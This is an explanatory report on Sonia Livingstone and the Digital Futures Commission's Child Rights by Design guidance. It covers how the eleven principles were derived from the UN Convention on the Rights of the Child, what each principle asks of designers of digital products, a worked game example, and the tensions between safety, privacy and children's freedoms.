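# Child Rights by Design: Sonia Livingstone, the Digital Futures Commission and Their Eleven Principles for Digital Products

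## The commission, the children's rights treaty and how the guidance was made

The Digital Futures Commission's *Child Rights by Design* (2023) is a guide for people who make digital products that children use or that affect children in some other way. In it, Sonia Livingstone and Kruakae Pothong condense the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child (UNCRC), a 1989 treaty on the rights of everyone under 18, into eleven principles, each with questions for designers to ask as they work. They call their readers "innovators", a term that covers executives, marketers and company lawyers as well as designers and developers. The products covered include games for ten-year-olds, general social networks that ten-year-olds happen to use, and systems that children never touch, such as a camera in a public place or a school's record-keeping software.

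### The people and the money

Livingstone is a professor of social psychology at the London School of Economics (LSE) and founded EU Kids Online, a European research network on children's internet use. Pothong, a researcher on the commission, had earlier studied youth juries, in which young people deliberate about how the internet should work. Baroness Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, founded the 5Rights Foundation, a charity that campaigns for children's rights online.

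The Digital Futures Commission was a research collaboration, despite its official-sounding name. 5Rights hosted it, and Kidron and Livingstone led it, as the Joan Ganz Cooney Center announced in *Introducing the Digital Futures Commission*. It launched publicly in November 2020 and ended in 2023, though *Playful by Design*, a later paper on its findings, gives its start as 2019. 5Rights funded the work and LSE gave support in kind. The final report, *Digital Futures Commission* (Livingstone, Pothong and Kidron, 2023), also acknowledges a contribution from the LEGO Group in 2020/21.

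The fourteen commissioners included Kidron, Livingstone, academics from Leeds, Durham and Dublin, the head of the Behavioural Insights Team (which applies psychology to public policy), an AI ethics specialist from the accountancy firm EY, and people from the BBC, the LEGO Group and Erase All Kittens, which makes a coding game. The last three organisations also explained their design processes to the researchers. A campaigning charity paid for the guidance, the charity's founder sat on the commission and wrote the foreword, and some of the companies the guidance addresses helped to shape it.

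The work had three streams: play, education data and guidance for innovators. The play stream contributed most directly to the eleven principles. Researchers took eight qualities of free play from the literature and added four after consulting children, parents and professionals, as Livingstone recounts in *Embedding children's rights in the digital environment*. They then worked out which features of digital products help or hinder those qualities and applied the analysis to eight products, including Minecraft, Roblox and TikTok. This research led to Playful by Design, a set of seven principles with a deck of cards for designers. Some of the seven, such as "Be Age Appropriate" and "Ensure Safety", reappear almost unchanged in the later guidance. "Adopt Ethical Commercial Models", which tells designers to cut back features that prolong use, is close in substance to the later principle on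 agency.

The education stream began with a concern that schools and companies too rarely share children's data for children's benefit. The researchers soon decided that weak data governance made sharing risky. They studied Google Classroom and ClassDojo, two products common in UK schools, and found companies using pupils' personal data for commercial purposes, including marketing and new products. In the commission's survey of 6- to 17-year-olds, only one in five said their school had talked to them about what data its EdTech (digital products for teaching, learning or school administration) processes. Livingstone and Pothong later used both streams as test cases for the third.

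### The treaty and whom it binds

The UN General Assembly adopted the *Convention on the Rights of the Child* on 20 November 1989, and it came into force the following September. No human rights treaty has more ratifications. The United States has signed it but, as the media policy journal InterMedia notes, is the only state not to have ratified it.

The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child (UNCRC) was drafted before the web existed. To bring it up to date, the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, the expert body that monitors the treaty, issued General Comment No 25, which sets out how the UNCRC applies to the digital environment. The Committee adopted it in February 2021, and the official text is dated 2 March (United Nations, 2021). General comments interpret the treaty for governments. They carry weight with courts and regulators but are not legally binding, as Sylwander (2026)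 explains in *Mapping the global impact of UNCRC General comment No. 25*. InterMedia has mistakenly described them as binding.

Livingstone was involved with this document well before the commission used it. She and the children's rights specialists Gerison Lansdown and Amanda Third argued for it in a report for the Children's Commissioner for England, *Case for a UNCRC General Comment on Children's Rights and Digital Media* (2017), which reviewed the evidence, collected expert views and proposed a structure. The Committee decided in 2018 to go ahead. 5Rights then chaired the steering group that developed the text, according to the 5Rights Foundation's *Five years of General comment No. 25* (2026), and Livingstone was a member (Livingstone, 2021). The drafters consulted the public, children and experts around the world. Livingstone, Third and Lansdown (2024) recall in *Children vs adults*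 that the hardest arguments were over protection versus participation, age, and the meaning of "best interests". The Committee's adoption gives the text its authority, but the people who turned it into design principles were to some extent summarising their own work.

The guidance draws throughout on the treaty's principle of the best interests of the child. Article 3(1) requires these interests to be "a primary consideration" in all actions concerning children. The word "a" leaves room for other considerations, including profit. Livingstone and Pothong take this to mean that a company should give children's wellbeing, growth, development and agency at least as much weight as its own interests. They add that a decision cannot be in children's best interests if it conflicts with their rights, taken as a whole.

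Article 3(1) names welfare institutions, courts, administrative authorities and legislatures. Courts and welfare bodies usually decide about one child whose circumstances they know. The designers of a digital service decide for all its users at once and often cannot tell which are children, a difficulty that the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Embedding the Best Interests of Children* raised when the commission began. They therefore have to judge the interests of a population.

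The treaty's other recurring idea, evolving capacities, comes from Article 5, on parents. States must respect the guidance that parents give, so long as it fits "the evolving capacities of the child". Children gain understanding gradually, and responsibility for decisions should pass to them as they do. For designers, this means that users under 18 are not all alike. The idea's legal standing is a little uncertain. Varadan argues in *The Principle of Evolving Capacities* that it informs the whole treaty, but the Committee does not list it among the treaty's general principles, which are non-discrimination, best interests, the right to life, survival and development, and the right to be heard.

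All of these duties fall on states. Under Article 4 of the United Nations treaty, governments must take "all appropriate legislative, administrative, and other measures" to put the rights into effect, but the article has no instructions for companies. General Comment No 25 partly fills this gap. In it the Committee wrote that businesses should respect children's rights and prevent and remedy abuses, and that states must ensure that they do. This sets an expectation for companies, but the obligation is on governments and affects a company only when a government passes a law or a regulator enforces one.

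Brazil's 2025 statute on children in the digital environment cites the general comment and makes limits on profiling (the automated use of personal data to predict or influence what a person does or likes) legally binding, as Sylwander reports. Sylwander also found that in several countries the comment's authority is accepted in speeches but resisted once it implies enforceable duties for companies. 5Rights funded Sylwander's study, so its broader conclusions about the comment's influence call for some caution, but the statute's reference to the comment is easy to check. Where no such law exists, following Child Rights by Design is voluntary for companies.

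### What "by design" means here

Building in a value "by design" means making it part of a product from the start instead of adding it afterwards. Besides making a moral case for this, Livingstone and Pothong argue that refitting a finished product to respect rights can be difficult and expensive.

Privacy by design and safety by design are older and narrower than Child Rights by Design. Privacy by design concerns how a product collects, uses and protects personal data. Safety by design, which Australia's eSafety Commissioner turned into a set of principles in 2019, concerns preventing harm to users. Livingstone and Pothong include both among their eleven principles. They call safety, security and privacy "hygiene factors", meaning that a product must have them but needs more to be good for children. A chat app could be private and safe and still offer a child nothing to learn, no way to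 take part in public life and no say in how it works. The paper *Playful by Design* suggests two reasons why the narrower approaches have made more progress: there are more rules for minimising harm than for enabling benefit, and it is easier to tell designers what to avoid than what to aim for.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, issued the Age Appropriate Design Code, a statutory set of 15 standards for online services that children are likely to use. Its first standard makes the child's best interests a primary consideration, and its twelfth requires profiling to be off by default. Because the code is based on data protection law, it covers what a service does with personal data. Child Rights by Design covers much more but has no legal force. The Digital Futures Commission treats the code as one of the laws and standards that a responsible company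 should already be following.

The phrase was in use before Livingstone and Pothong adopted it. Pedro Hartung, a Brazilian lawyer, wrote a UNICEF brief in November 2020 proposing a "children's rights-by-design" standard for technology companies' use of data. In 2021 Isabella Henriques and Hartung applied the idea to AI in education. The 2023 guidance cites both. A network called Designing for Children's Rights had published its own design guide in 2017, and the Dutch Code for Children's Rights followed in 2021. The commission added to this work by going through the whole treaty and condensing it into eleven principles.

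### From company interviews to school workshops

The work took three years, and the guidance's annex divides it into four steps. The researchers first consulted 19 experts from digital media, toy, education, games and social media companies, ranging from start-ups to multinationals. When asked how they designed for children, designers talked about safety but were unsure which other rights to consider.

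The team then looked at what companies declare in public. Early in 2022 they checked the websites of 52 products and services that children use, including games, smart toys, EdTech and health apps, for explicit statements of compliance with laws and standards. Livingstone and Pothong, in *The compliance gap in digital products likely to be used by children*, report claims covering 25 different standards and regulations, with an average of 5.1 per company. In July 2020 the average had been 2.5. The figures for particular kinds of rule varied a good deal:

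- 35 of the 52 products had a statement on modern slavery law, the most common claim.
- 27 claimed compliance with data protection regulation such as the UK GDPR.
- 44%, or about 23 products, claimed compliance with rules on non-discrimination and equal access.
- Only seven mentioned product safety standards and consumer protection regulations.

Livingstone and Pothong infer that companies advertise compliance with rules that have "teeth". That may be right, but the top of the list has a simpler explanation. UK law requires large companies to publish a modern slavery statement, so a count of website statements was likely to find many of them. They also point out that a company may comply with a rule without announcing it, and that not every rule applies to every product. The review is therefore weak evidence of how companies treat children, though it is decent evidence of what they choose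 to tell the public.

The guidance also drew on Playful by Design, which provided a public consultation and a worked example of turning one right, the right to play, into specific design features.

The researchers also gathered about 100 laws, policy documents, industry standards and codes of practice, and sorted them by whether they dealt with rights and ethics, digital technology, children, or some combination. They chose ten to study closely and coded them first by UNCRC article, then against General Comment No 25. The ten included the Dutch and Australian principles already mentioned, a Council of Europe handbook, an OECD recommendation and the UK government's Secure by Design. One was the commission's own Playful by Design, and another was an engineering standard from the professional body IEEE that builds on principles 5Rights had written. The ten documents are therefore not fully independent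 sources of support for the final eleven principles.

The fourth step was to ask children. The annex reports 20 workshops with 143 children aged 8 to 14, in four schools "in different cities around the UK". The final report gives the ages as 6 to 15, and the guidance itself quotes children aged 7 to 8. The companion methods report, *Children's Rights through Children's Eyes* (Pothong and Livingstone, 2023), resolves most of these differences. It lists the school years as Year 3 to Year 9, which makes the children 7 to 14. All four schools were in England, two in Greater London, one in Yorkshire and one in Essex. The participant table shows nine sessions in July 2022, and its numbers add up to 142 children. The figure of 20 workshops presumably counts the smaller groups into which the sessions split.

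Each session fitted into a school period of 50 to 60 minutes. Children wrote down or drew the apps they used, then looked at cartoons illustrating their rights. In small groups they took two or three of the eleven principles, talked about what each meant to them, and sorted the apps into good and bad for each one. At the end they wished for changes or wrote letters to the boss of an app. One Year 8 pupil asked for "higher censorship" of gruesome clips, while another, whom Pothong and Livingstone quote in *Consulting children about their rights in a digital world*, objected to chat filters on free speech grounds.

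The researchers found the schools through their personal and professional networks. Of the 142 children in the table, 56 were in Year 3. None was over 14, although the treaty protects people up to 18 and older teenagers have the strongest claim to decide for themselves.

The eleven principles already existed when the researchers entered the classrooms, although the annex presents them as the outcome of all four steps. The moderators introduced them one at a time, with prompts that led children towards the commission's definitions, and the researchers later coded the transcripts under the same eleven headings. Pothong and Livingstone write that the children understood all eleven. The children's words shaped how the guidance explains each principle, and many of those words appear in it. But this procedure could hardly have shown that a principle was missing or that two should be combined.

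### Sorting forty articles into eleven principles

Governments that have ratified the UNCRC report regularly to the Committee, which groups the articles under headings for this purpose. To make the list, Livingstone and Pothong started from that grouping and adjusted it in the light of General Comment No 25. The first, second and fourth columns below come from the guidance's annex, and the third briefly explains the articles.

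| Principle | UNCRC articles | What the articles concern | General Comment No 25 paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity and diversity | 2, 9–11, 18, 20–23, 25, 27, 30, 35, 37–38, 40 | Non-discrimination, family and alternative care, disability, refugees, minorities, trafficking, detention, war, youth justice | 9–11, 87, 114–122 |
| Best interests | 3(1) | Best interests as a primary consideration | 12, 13, 88 |
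| Consultation | 12 | The right to be heard | 16–18 |
| Age appropriate | 5, 18 | Parental guidance, evolving capacities, parents' responsibilities | 15, 19–21, 84–86 |
| Responsible | 4, 42 | Putting the treaty into effect and making it known | 22–27, 33, 35–39, 43–49, 123–124 |
| Participation | 7, 8, 13–15, 17 | Name and identity, expression, belief, association, access to information | 50–66, 79 |
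| Privacy | 16 | Privacy | 67–78 |
| Safety | 19, 34, 39 | Violence, sexual exploitation, recovery from abuse | 80–83 |
| Wellbeing | 6, 23, 24, 26, 27, 33 | Life and development, disability, health, social security, living standards, drugs | 14, 89–98 |
| Development | 28–31 | Education, minority culture, rest and play | 99–111 |
| Agency | 32, 36 | Economic and other exploitation | 40–42, 112–113 |

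The commission describes this as a synthesis of the treaty's 54 articles, but the table covers only 40 of them, Articles 2 to 40 and Article 42. Little of substance is missing. Article 1 defines a child, Article 41 preserves any other law that is more favourable to children, and Articles 43 to 54 deal with the Committee, ratification and similar procedural matters.

Four rights each got their own principle. Best interests and the right to be heard did because they are general principles of the treaty, and privacy and protection from commercial exploitation did because they matter particularly to digital providers. The largest merged principle, equity and diversity, combines non-discrimination, family life and the protection of children in vulnerable situations. It covers 16 articles, on subjects as far apart as adoption and armed conflict. Non-discrimination is also a general principle of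 the treaty, as is the right to life, survival and development, which is grouped with health under wellbeing.

Articles 18, 23, 27 and 30 each appear twice, apparently because each covers more than one topic. Article 23, for instance, concerns children with disabilities, so it bears on both fair treatment and health. Article 30 protects the culture, language and religion of minority and indigenous children, so it belongs under both equity and development.

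*Realising children's rights in the digital age* reports that ySKILLS, a European research project on digital skills with 16 partners in 13 countries, arranged its findings under the same eleven headings and developed them further.

Two principles in the table depart further from the treaty's wording than the rest. Articles 4 and 42 require governments to implement and publicise the treaty, but under "Responsible" they become a company's duty to know and follow the laws that affect children. Under the agency principle, designers should reduce compulsive and exploitative features, but the articles it rests on concern child labour and other exploitation and were written before endless feeds existed. The table supports the link to design by citing paragraphs of General Comment No 25 on advertising and marketing to children. A company that disputed either principle would be disputing the Committee's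 interpretation of the treaty, and the commission's reading of that interpretation, more than the 1989 text.

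## What the eleven principles ask of designers

According to 5Rights Foundation's *Who is this for?*, the Digital Futures Commission wrote the guidance especially for designers, but its term "innovators" also covers people who work on standards, compliance and procurement in public bodies and charities. The guidance is therefore meant for a council officer who buys software for schools as well as for the developer who wrote it. The principles apply equally to products made for children, other products they use, and products that affect children who never use them, such as health databases.

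Each principle has a chapter with the rights involved, remarks from children, "stop and think" questions and links to design tools. Most chapters also cover the relevant law, mainly UK law as of March 2023, when the Online Safety Act was still a bill.

### Fairness, best interests and a say in the design

The equity and diversity principle combines the rights to equal treatment and to family life or alternative care with the special protection due to children with disabilities or in vulnerable situations. Designers have to treat children fairly, which may mean treating them differently. They also have to look beyond access, because a game that girls can download freely is still unfair if other players abuse them there. Cost also matters. One child of 7 or 8 wanted Dragon City to be free because it was harder to play without gems, the in-game currency. A designer could let players who never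 buy gems progress at a reasonable pace.

The best interests principle comes from a single provision, the duty to make children's interests a primary consideration. Most of the other chapters include design cases, but this one describes a procedure. The team finds out how a decision would affect children, asks them about it, weighs the rights involved against each other and against commercial pressures, and records enough to show how it did so. A team considering autoplay for a video app, for example, might write down the likely effects on children's sleep and on revenue side by side before anyone decides. Livingstone and Pothong criticise companies that can analyse their users' behaviour in detail but claim not to know which of them are children.

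Consultation applies the right to be heard to product development. Children should be able to influence a product while the company is still designing it, and the company should tell them afterwards what it did with their ideas. This differs from market research, which looks for gaps in the market, and from usability testing, which checks whether people can use the product. The guidance's model case is YOLO, a robot meant to encourage creative play. Over two years, children took part in every stage of its design and made decisions about its behaviour. Few companies are likely to go that far. A teenager in Essex expected companies to act on a child's suggestion only if it cost almost nothing or made them money.

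### Age, law and redress

The age-appropriate principle covers both children's evolving capacities and the support parents need to guide them. To keep children away from high-risk services, teams should "consider" age assurance (any method of estimating or verifying a user's age). But a product can also be too childish. One 7- or 8-year-old complained that a game their mother had chosen as right for their age was "really, really boring". Designers should think about how children can judge for themselves whether a product suits them, as some parents cannot advise them. They should also think about whether its features leave room for mistakes, for example by including an undo button.

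Under "Responsible", a company should know and obey the laws that affect children, offer a remedy when something goes wrong, and carry out a Child Rights Impact Assessment, a structured check of how a project may help or harm children's rights. Keeping up with the law alone is a lot of work, and the guidance suggests that start-ups ask their trade association first.

Designers have the most work to do on remedies. A child must be able to complain without fear of the consequences, use the complaints process easily and get a result. Livingstone and Pothong also cite an engineering standard that calls for reasonable response times and a way to take an unresolved appeal to an outside expert or regulator. A "report" button that produces only an automatic acknowledgement would fall well short of these requirements.

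### Taking part, privacy and safety

Participation concerns what children can do in society through a product, such as express opinions, find information, join groups or support a campaign. It is easily confused with consultation, which gives children a say in how a company designs the product. A company could run excellent workshops with children and still build an app on which they cannot discuss politics.

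The rights here are freedom of expression, thought, association and peaceful assembly, access to information, and identity. Designers should be open about any restrictions and check that safety measures do not take these freedoms away unnecessarily. Protection can also support these freedoms, because online hostility discourages children from speaking. One example in the guidance is an Instagram control that lets a child block an unwanted contact without that person knowing.

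Under the privacy principle, teams should collect only the data that a service needs, use it for the purpose they stated, keep it no longer than necessary and give users real control over it. Companies may still share data and make money from it, but only in ways that a child would reasonably expect. Threats to children's privacy come from other people, from institutions such as schools, and from companies. Even protective products can be intrusive, as when some parental control apps request access to a child's calendar, contacts, audio recordings and exact location. A more private design would request only the access that the parent's chosen controls need.

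Safety covers protecting children from violence, abuse, neglect and sexual exploitation, and helping them recover. Before choosing safety features, a team should assess the four kinds of risk that *The 4Cs* (Livingstone and Stoilova, 2021) defines by how the child becomes involved. The roles and examples below come from Better Internet for Kids (2025), a European Commission programme.

| Risk | Child's role | How the risk arises | Examples |
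|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Recipient | The child sees or engages with potentially harmful material | Violent or racist content, pornography |
| Contact | Participant | Someone targets the child with potentially harmful contact | Grooming, stalking |
| Conduct | Actor | The child witnesses, takes part in or suffers potentially harmful behaviour | Bullying, exclusion, sexual pressure |
| Contract | Consumer | A potentially harmful contract binds or exploits the child | Scams, gambling, identity theft |

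The word "potentially" matters in these definitions because Livingstone and Stoilova treat risk as the probability of harm. A child who sees pornography has encountered a risk but may not be harmed.

The original 2009 classification had only content, contact and conduct, with commercial risks running across all three. Organisations that adopted it mostly kept just the three headings, so commercial risks received less attention. A 2018 revision added contract, which covers agreements between a company and a parent or school as well as those with the child. Statutory safeguarding guidance for schools in England uses the term "commerce" for this category, according to Govender's *The 4 Cs of online safety*. Livingstone and Pothong describe the Online Safety Bill as requiring companies to assess content, contact and conduct risks, so a team that relied on the bill alone could have overlooked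 in-game spending.

Instagram lets users accept or refuse a message from another user, a simple measure against contact risk that a 13- or 14-year-old in the workshops praised. Livingstone and Pothong do not want designers to keep children safe by confining them to a small part of the internet.

### Wellbeing, development and agency

Wellbeing and development overlap, and they are harder to tell apart because the treaty's right to "life, survival and development" comes under wellbeing. Roughly, wellbeing is about a child's health and satisfaction with life, while development is about what the child learns, tries out and becomes. A spelling app could support development by teaching well but harm wellbeing by keeping a child awake until midnight.

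The wellbeing principle also covers disability, living standards and protection from drugs and addiction. Designers should make health information and support easy to reach and avoid features that encourage compulsive use. One suggestion is a game that involves physical exercise. Less screen time is not always the aim, because children with disabilities say that voice programs, spell checkers and online discussion groups give them opportunities they do not have offline.

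The development principle combines the rights to education, culture, play and rest. Livingstone and Pothong favour open-ended play over fixed routes that depend on popularity scores or advertising, and they want children to be free to experiment and take some risks. For culture, they suggest Minecraft "skins" (appearances for a player's character) that represent different ethnic origins. They call the evidence that EdTech improves teaching in formal schooling "less than compelling".

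The agency principle is based on children's right to protection from economic and other exploitation. Children should know what they have signed up for and be able to start and stop using a product easily. Products should not use dark patterns, which are interfaces that manipulate users' choices. In a game, this could mean removing the penalty for missing a day.

Exploitation here means an unfair exchange. Children often give data in exchange for digital services, a transaction that Atabey, Livingstone and Pothong (2023), in *When are commercial practices exploitative?*, call invisible. If the company gains a great deal and the child gains little, or loses an opportunity, the practice can be exploitative even if nobody can show that it harmed the child. Similarly, an employer who underpays a child exploits that child whether or not the work causes an injury. *The child's right to protection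 against economic exploitation in the digital world* applies the idea to profiling and commercialised play, including games that nudge children to buy items in order to advance.

This definition has a practical advantage, since it can be very hard to prove that one feature of one app harmed a child. But Livingstone and Pothong don't say how uneven an exchange has to be to count as exploitative. They accept that companies may make a profit and that some persuasive design is harmless. In their view, a practice becomes exploitative when commercial interests take priority over the child's best interests, which leaves a lot to judgement. Complying may also cost money. A small game developer told the researchers that addictive features are easy to add, and that a studio whose game is fun without them has probably spent quite a bit working out how.

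### When to ask the questions

Livingstone and Pothong link the principles to the Double Diamond, the UK Design Council's four-phase model of the design process. Each diamond represents a team opening up possibilities and then narrowing them down. The team investigates the problem in the discover phase, settles on a design brief in the define phase, tries out possible solutions in the develop phase, and arrives at one that works in the deliver phase.

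Each chapter has "stop and think" questions for every phase, usually two per phase. The table paraphrases some general questions, which cover all eleven principles, alongside some from the agency chapter.

| Phase | General question | Agency question |
|---|---|---|
| Discover | What intended or unintended effects might the product have on the principles? | Does the business model need features that undermine children's choices? |
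| Define | Which principles are priorities in the brief, and should others be? | Is there a business model that does not exploit children? |
| Develop | Which features matter in comparing solutions, and what evidence supports them? | Why might children still find it hard to stop? |
| Deliver | Has the team checked the solution against the principles? | Does the solution put children's interests ahead of the company's? |

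The order matters most for the business model, because a team can still change how the product will make money during discovery but probably not just before launch. The Digital Futures Commission matched questions to phases with the help of designers and developers. Innovators often told the researchers that real projects are messier than the diagram and return to earlier steps. The model also ends at delivery, although companies keep changing digital products after launch. A few questions look further ahead, such as one in the wellbeing chapter about evaluating long-term effects.

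5Rights Foundation's *11-point checklist* condenses the guidance into one question and one instruction per principle. For safety, the question is whether the team has adopted safety by design, and the instruction is to take steps to embed it. The checklist is not much help by itself, and it has no score or pass mark. The commission calls the guidance a road map and warns against using it to tick boxes. Teams can best use the checklist as an index, returning to the relevant chapter when they answer "no" to a question.

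### The eight steps of an impact assessment

A Child Rights Impact Assessment is a larger job than anything else on the checklist. The 2023 guidance mentions that it has eight steps but does not list them. An earlier report for the commission does. Mukherjee, Pothong and Livingstone (2021), in *Child Rights Impact Assessment*, describe the typical process as follows:

1. Prepare core questions that consider the whole child and the full range of children's rights.
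2. Screen the proposal to see whether it needs a full assessment.
3. Scope the work by identifying what information is available.
4. Gather evidence and consult children.
5. Assess the likely benefits and harms for children's rights.
6. Recommend changes or alternatives that would reduce the harms.
7. Set out when and how to monitor and evaluate the proposal.
8. Publish a child-friendly report with a non-technical summary.

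Governments were the first to use the method, so the steps use the word "proposal" where a company would say "product". Mukherjee and colleagues recommend assessments before a decision and again afterwards, when the actual effects are visible. Many of the steps resemble the "stop and think" questions, but the last step, publication, goes well beyond them, because a company could answer every question in the guidance without publishing anything. The method has no single standard version, but UNICEF's *Assessing child rights impacts in relation to the digital environment* offers one designed for companies that make or use digital technology, with a spreadsheet for assessors to fill in.

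### A learning game, phase by phase

The guidance illustrates its use with the example of a company developing a tablet game to teach science, technology, engineering and maths to children aged 10 or older. The initial purchase includes five games, and customers can pay extra to expand the product.

Livingstone and Pothong suggest that the company might put age appropriateness first, to appeal to its intended users, and might expect the game to support children's development. They warn that the game's mechanics and data collection may also raise issues of equity and diversity, safety and agency. They refer the reader to the relevant chapters and the checklist. They do not link the pricing to any principle, and they omit privacy even though the game collects data. The chapters fill most of these gaps.

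| Part of the game | Principles named in the example | Principles that the chapters add |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing | None | Equity and diversity (cost), agency (pressure to buy), safety (contract risk) |
| Game mechanics | Equity and diversity, safety, agency | Wellbeing (compulsive use) |
| Data collection | Equity and diversity, safety, agency | Privacy, best interests (use of children's data) |

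The commission's questions can be used to take the game through the four phases, but the commission does not do this itself. The answers that follow are therefore illustrations, not its advice.

In the discover phase, the team would find out who is likely to play. "Aged 10 or older" covers both primary school pupils and 17-year-olds, and younger siblings may play too. The team could interview children to learn whether those who cannot afford the extras would feel left out, or whether a puzzle that relies on colour would exclude some players. The team would also list the risks. Paid extras create a contract risk, and a chat function would add contact and conduct risks.

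The brief from the define phase could then require the five included games to teach a complete topic, so that the extras add variety but no child needs them to keep up. It could limit data collection to the progress records the game needs to set its difficulty. If the company's profits depend on children pestering their parents for the next expansion, the team should look for another business model. A single, higher price would remove that pressure but might make the game too expensive for poorer families.

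During development, the team would compare working versions. One might interrupt a lesson with a locked level and urge the child to buy it, while another keeps all purchases in an area for parents. The parents' area is legally safer because, according to the guidance, direct appeals to children to buy probably breach UK consumer regulations. The team would also need to test rewards, such as a bonus for playing every day. The bonus brings children back, but trials might show that they return to protect it and learn little. If the software uses progress records to predict a child's performance, the team also has to consider whether this counts as profiling, which the Age Appropriate Design Code requires to be off by default.

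In the deliver phase, the team would check its chosen version against all eleven principles, including any it left out of the brief. It would ask children of different ages whether they enjoy the game and can stop when they want to, and it would make sure that a child can report an accidental purchase and get help. After launch, the team could see from complaints and spending records whether children are buying extras by mistake, and the company could still change how it sells them.

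## Conflicts between the principles and evidence from practice

The case for Child Rights by Design depends on four premises: design choices affect children's rights, companies as well as states must respect those rights, safety and privacy alone are not enough, and companies will act on voluntary guidance. Livingstone and Pothong do not list these premises themselves, but the guidance would lose much of its point if any were false. The fourth premise is the weakest, and the guidance's foreword gives a reason to doubt it.

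### Four premises

Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, had adults and teenagers use a mock social media platform with protective settings already switched on, and 95% still had them on at the end. *Growing up in the online world* (2026), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's July response to a government consultation on children's online lives, reports the result. People may behave differently on a real platform, but the test suggests that most users keep the default settings chosen for them.

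The premise concerns rights, and a company can infringe a child's rights without measurably reducing the child's wellbeing. For example, an app that shows a child's location to strangers by default has compromised the child's privacy even if nobody looks. The premise can therefore hold even if design does children little harm, as a sceptic could argue from the current evidence. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reported in a June progress statement that the government's panel of academic experts had taken the preliminary view that the negative effects of social media are small when averaged across the population. Researchers also do not know whether heavy use causes poor mental health or merely accompanies it. However, the average hides the harms that the panel did recognise for high-risk children.

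The European project ySKILLS found some support for the idea that teaching children to use the internet well might achieve more than redesigning it. Children with better digital skills came across more risky content but did not suffer more harm, possibly because they coped better. The project also found that dark patterns can work on children however skilled they are, so education alone is not enough.

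The second premise, on companies, is hard to reconcile with Livingstone's own later work. The Digital Futures for Children centre, the commission's successor, published a report on the misuse of "best interests", *The best interests of the child in the digital environment*. In it, Livingstone, Cantwell and colleagues (2024) argue that determining what is best for children is an obligation of states and "cannot be left to technology companies". Yet under the 2023 guidance, product teams are meant to weigh children's rights against each other and against commercial pressure.

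The two positions are compatible if respecting rights and determining best interests are different tasks. A company should then avoid infringing any right, review its likely effects on children and follow the state's determinations, but it should not declare its own compromise to be in children's best interests. This division of labour is sensible, but governments have made no determination about most small design decisions, which the project team still has to make.

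A company could object to the third premise that it has to address some principles before others. Ofcom found that children still encounter harmful content, even though the Online Safety Act now requires services to protect them, and according to the June statement, the major services have not committed to changes on the scale needed. With a fixed budget, it seems reasonable to improve that protection before adding creative tools. *Playful by Design* says that children's rights are interdependent and "must not be ranked". This does not help a company much in dividing its budget, and the guidance includes a question about which principles are priorities in a team's brief.

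A better reply is that efforts to keep children safe can have side effects. According to ySKILLS, these efforts have unintentionally made children fearful of the internet and more aware of its risks than its benefits. A team that measures only safety would miss this effect. The premise therefore holds up better as advice on what to check than as advice on what to fund first.

Kidron's foreword undermines the fourth premise. She writes that designers are excited and able to design for children, and that the barriers mostly "lie in the priorities of the businesses for whom they work". If she is right, advice to designers reaches people who often cannot act on it. Kidron also addresses chief executives and investors, but an appeal alone will not change a company that profits from compulsive use.

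Voluntary guidance can be defended on the grounds that it gives designers a vocabulary for arguing with their managers, and that companies hoping to sell in Europe have a commercial reason to prepare for its rules. Pothong and Livingstone (2025) make the second point in *Global developers' insights into Child Rights by Design*. They also recommend better regulation and a business case for children's rights, which suggests that they do not expect guidance to be enough on its own. A more defensible version of the premise is that some companies will act voluntarily and the rest will act only if the law requires it.

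### Where the principles conflict

Safety measures often limit what children can say and find. One young person told the government's consultation that social media helps LGBTQ+ children feel safe when they "can't come out to anyone in real life". A filter that blocked all discussion of sexuality would protect some younger users but cut this young person off from that support. Restricting messages from strangers would be narrower, but it would also make it harder to find people in the same position. Livingstone, Pothong and Kidron leave a related problem for game designers open in the commission's final report. Play experts think children need to push boundaries and take risks, and a thoroughly safe product may not let them.

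Age assurance conflicts with privacy because a service must check adults as well to identify which of its users are children. Dittmer, Candia and Dhman (2026), in *Children's Digital Rights Need More Than a False Promise of Safety*, warn on behalf of Amnesty International that age checks create new data trails, security risks and opportunities for surveillance. Light checks collect less data but are easy to evade. The charity Internet Matters found that 32% of children said they had bypassed an age check, most often by entering a false birth date (13% of 9- to 16-year-olds) or borrowing someone's account (9%). A stronger check would stop most false birth dates but would require better evidence of who the user is.

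A service can avoid part of this conflict by giving everyone the protective settings and checking age only for features unsuitable for children. This would work for autoplay or public profiles but not for pornography. Sometimes privacy takes priority. For example, the UK government decided not to put age limits on virtual private networks, which hide a user's location and can help children get round restrictions. Its July response cites polling in which children who used these networks did so mostly to protect their privacy.

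Engagement and agency are harder to separate, because the same feature can serve both. Colvert, Pothong and Livingstone report in *Playful by Design* that many products with compulsive features support open-ended, social and stimulating play but reduce safety and children's control over when they play. Adults can also mistake absorption for compulsion. Removing everything that holds a child's attention would remove much of the fun, so the agency principle's test of whether a child can stop easily is more useful.

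The government plans a version of this for 16- and 17-year-olds on social media. Autoplay and personalised feeds will be off by default, with a curfew from midnight to 6am, and users will be able to change all of these settings. In principle, this respects their growing independence. But if Ofcom's 95% is close to right for real platforms, few teenagers will change the settings, and the state will have decided for most of them, as companies did when they had autoplay on by default.

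Parental control raises the question of how long parents should decide for their children. Several countries' data protection laws mention children's best interests but rely on parental consent alone to uphold their rights. Livingstone, Cantwell and colleagues warn that this can give parents undue control over children's access to the digital world. They cite a 2023 statement by the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child that parents' right to guide their children is not absolute. They also point to a South African charter on social media that advises parents and children without equating parental consent with the child's best interests. A designer could apply this by reducing parental oversight as a child gets older and by showing the child what the parent can see.

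### Whether "best interests" can settle a conflict

The UN Committee's General Comment No 14 (2013) ties best interests to the full enjoyment of all the treaty's rights and to the child's holistic development, so best interests is not a separate good to weigh against those rights. Livingstone, Cantwell and colleagues argue that in most cases nobody needs to invoke it, because the task is simply to respect every right. A formal determination becomes necessary when several rights are in tension or when a third party's claims threaten them.

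Decisions must not conflict with children's rights as a whole, and the Digital Futures Commission's *Best Interests* chapter also rules out making them without consulting children. People affected by a decision should be able to challenge it. Within those limits, the decision-maker compares likely harms and benefits, as the children's rights specialist Gerison Lansdown explains in *The best interests of children in the digital world*, her Digital Futures Commission interview with Livingstone. An impact assessment might show that the potential harm to some children outweighs what others would gain in freedom of expression or association, which would justify putting protection first.

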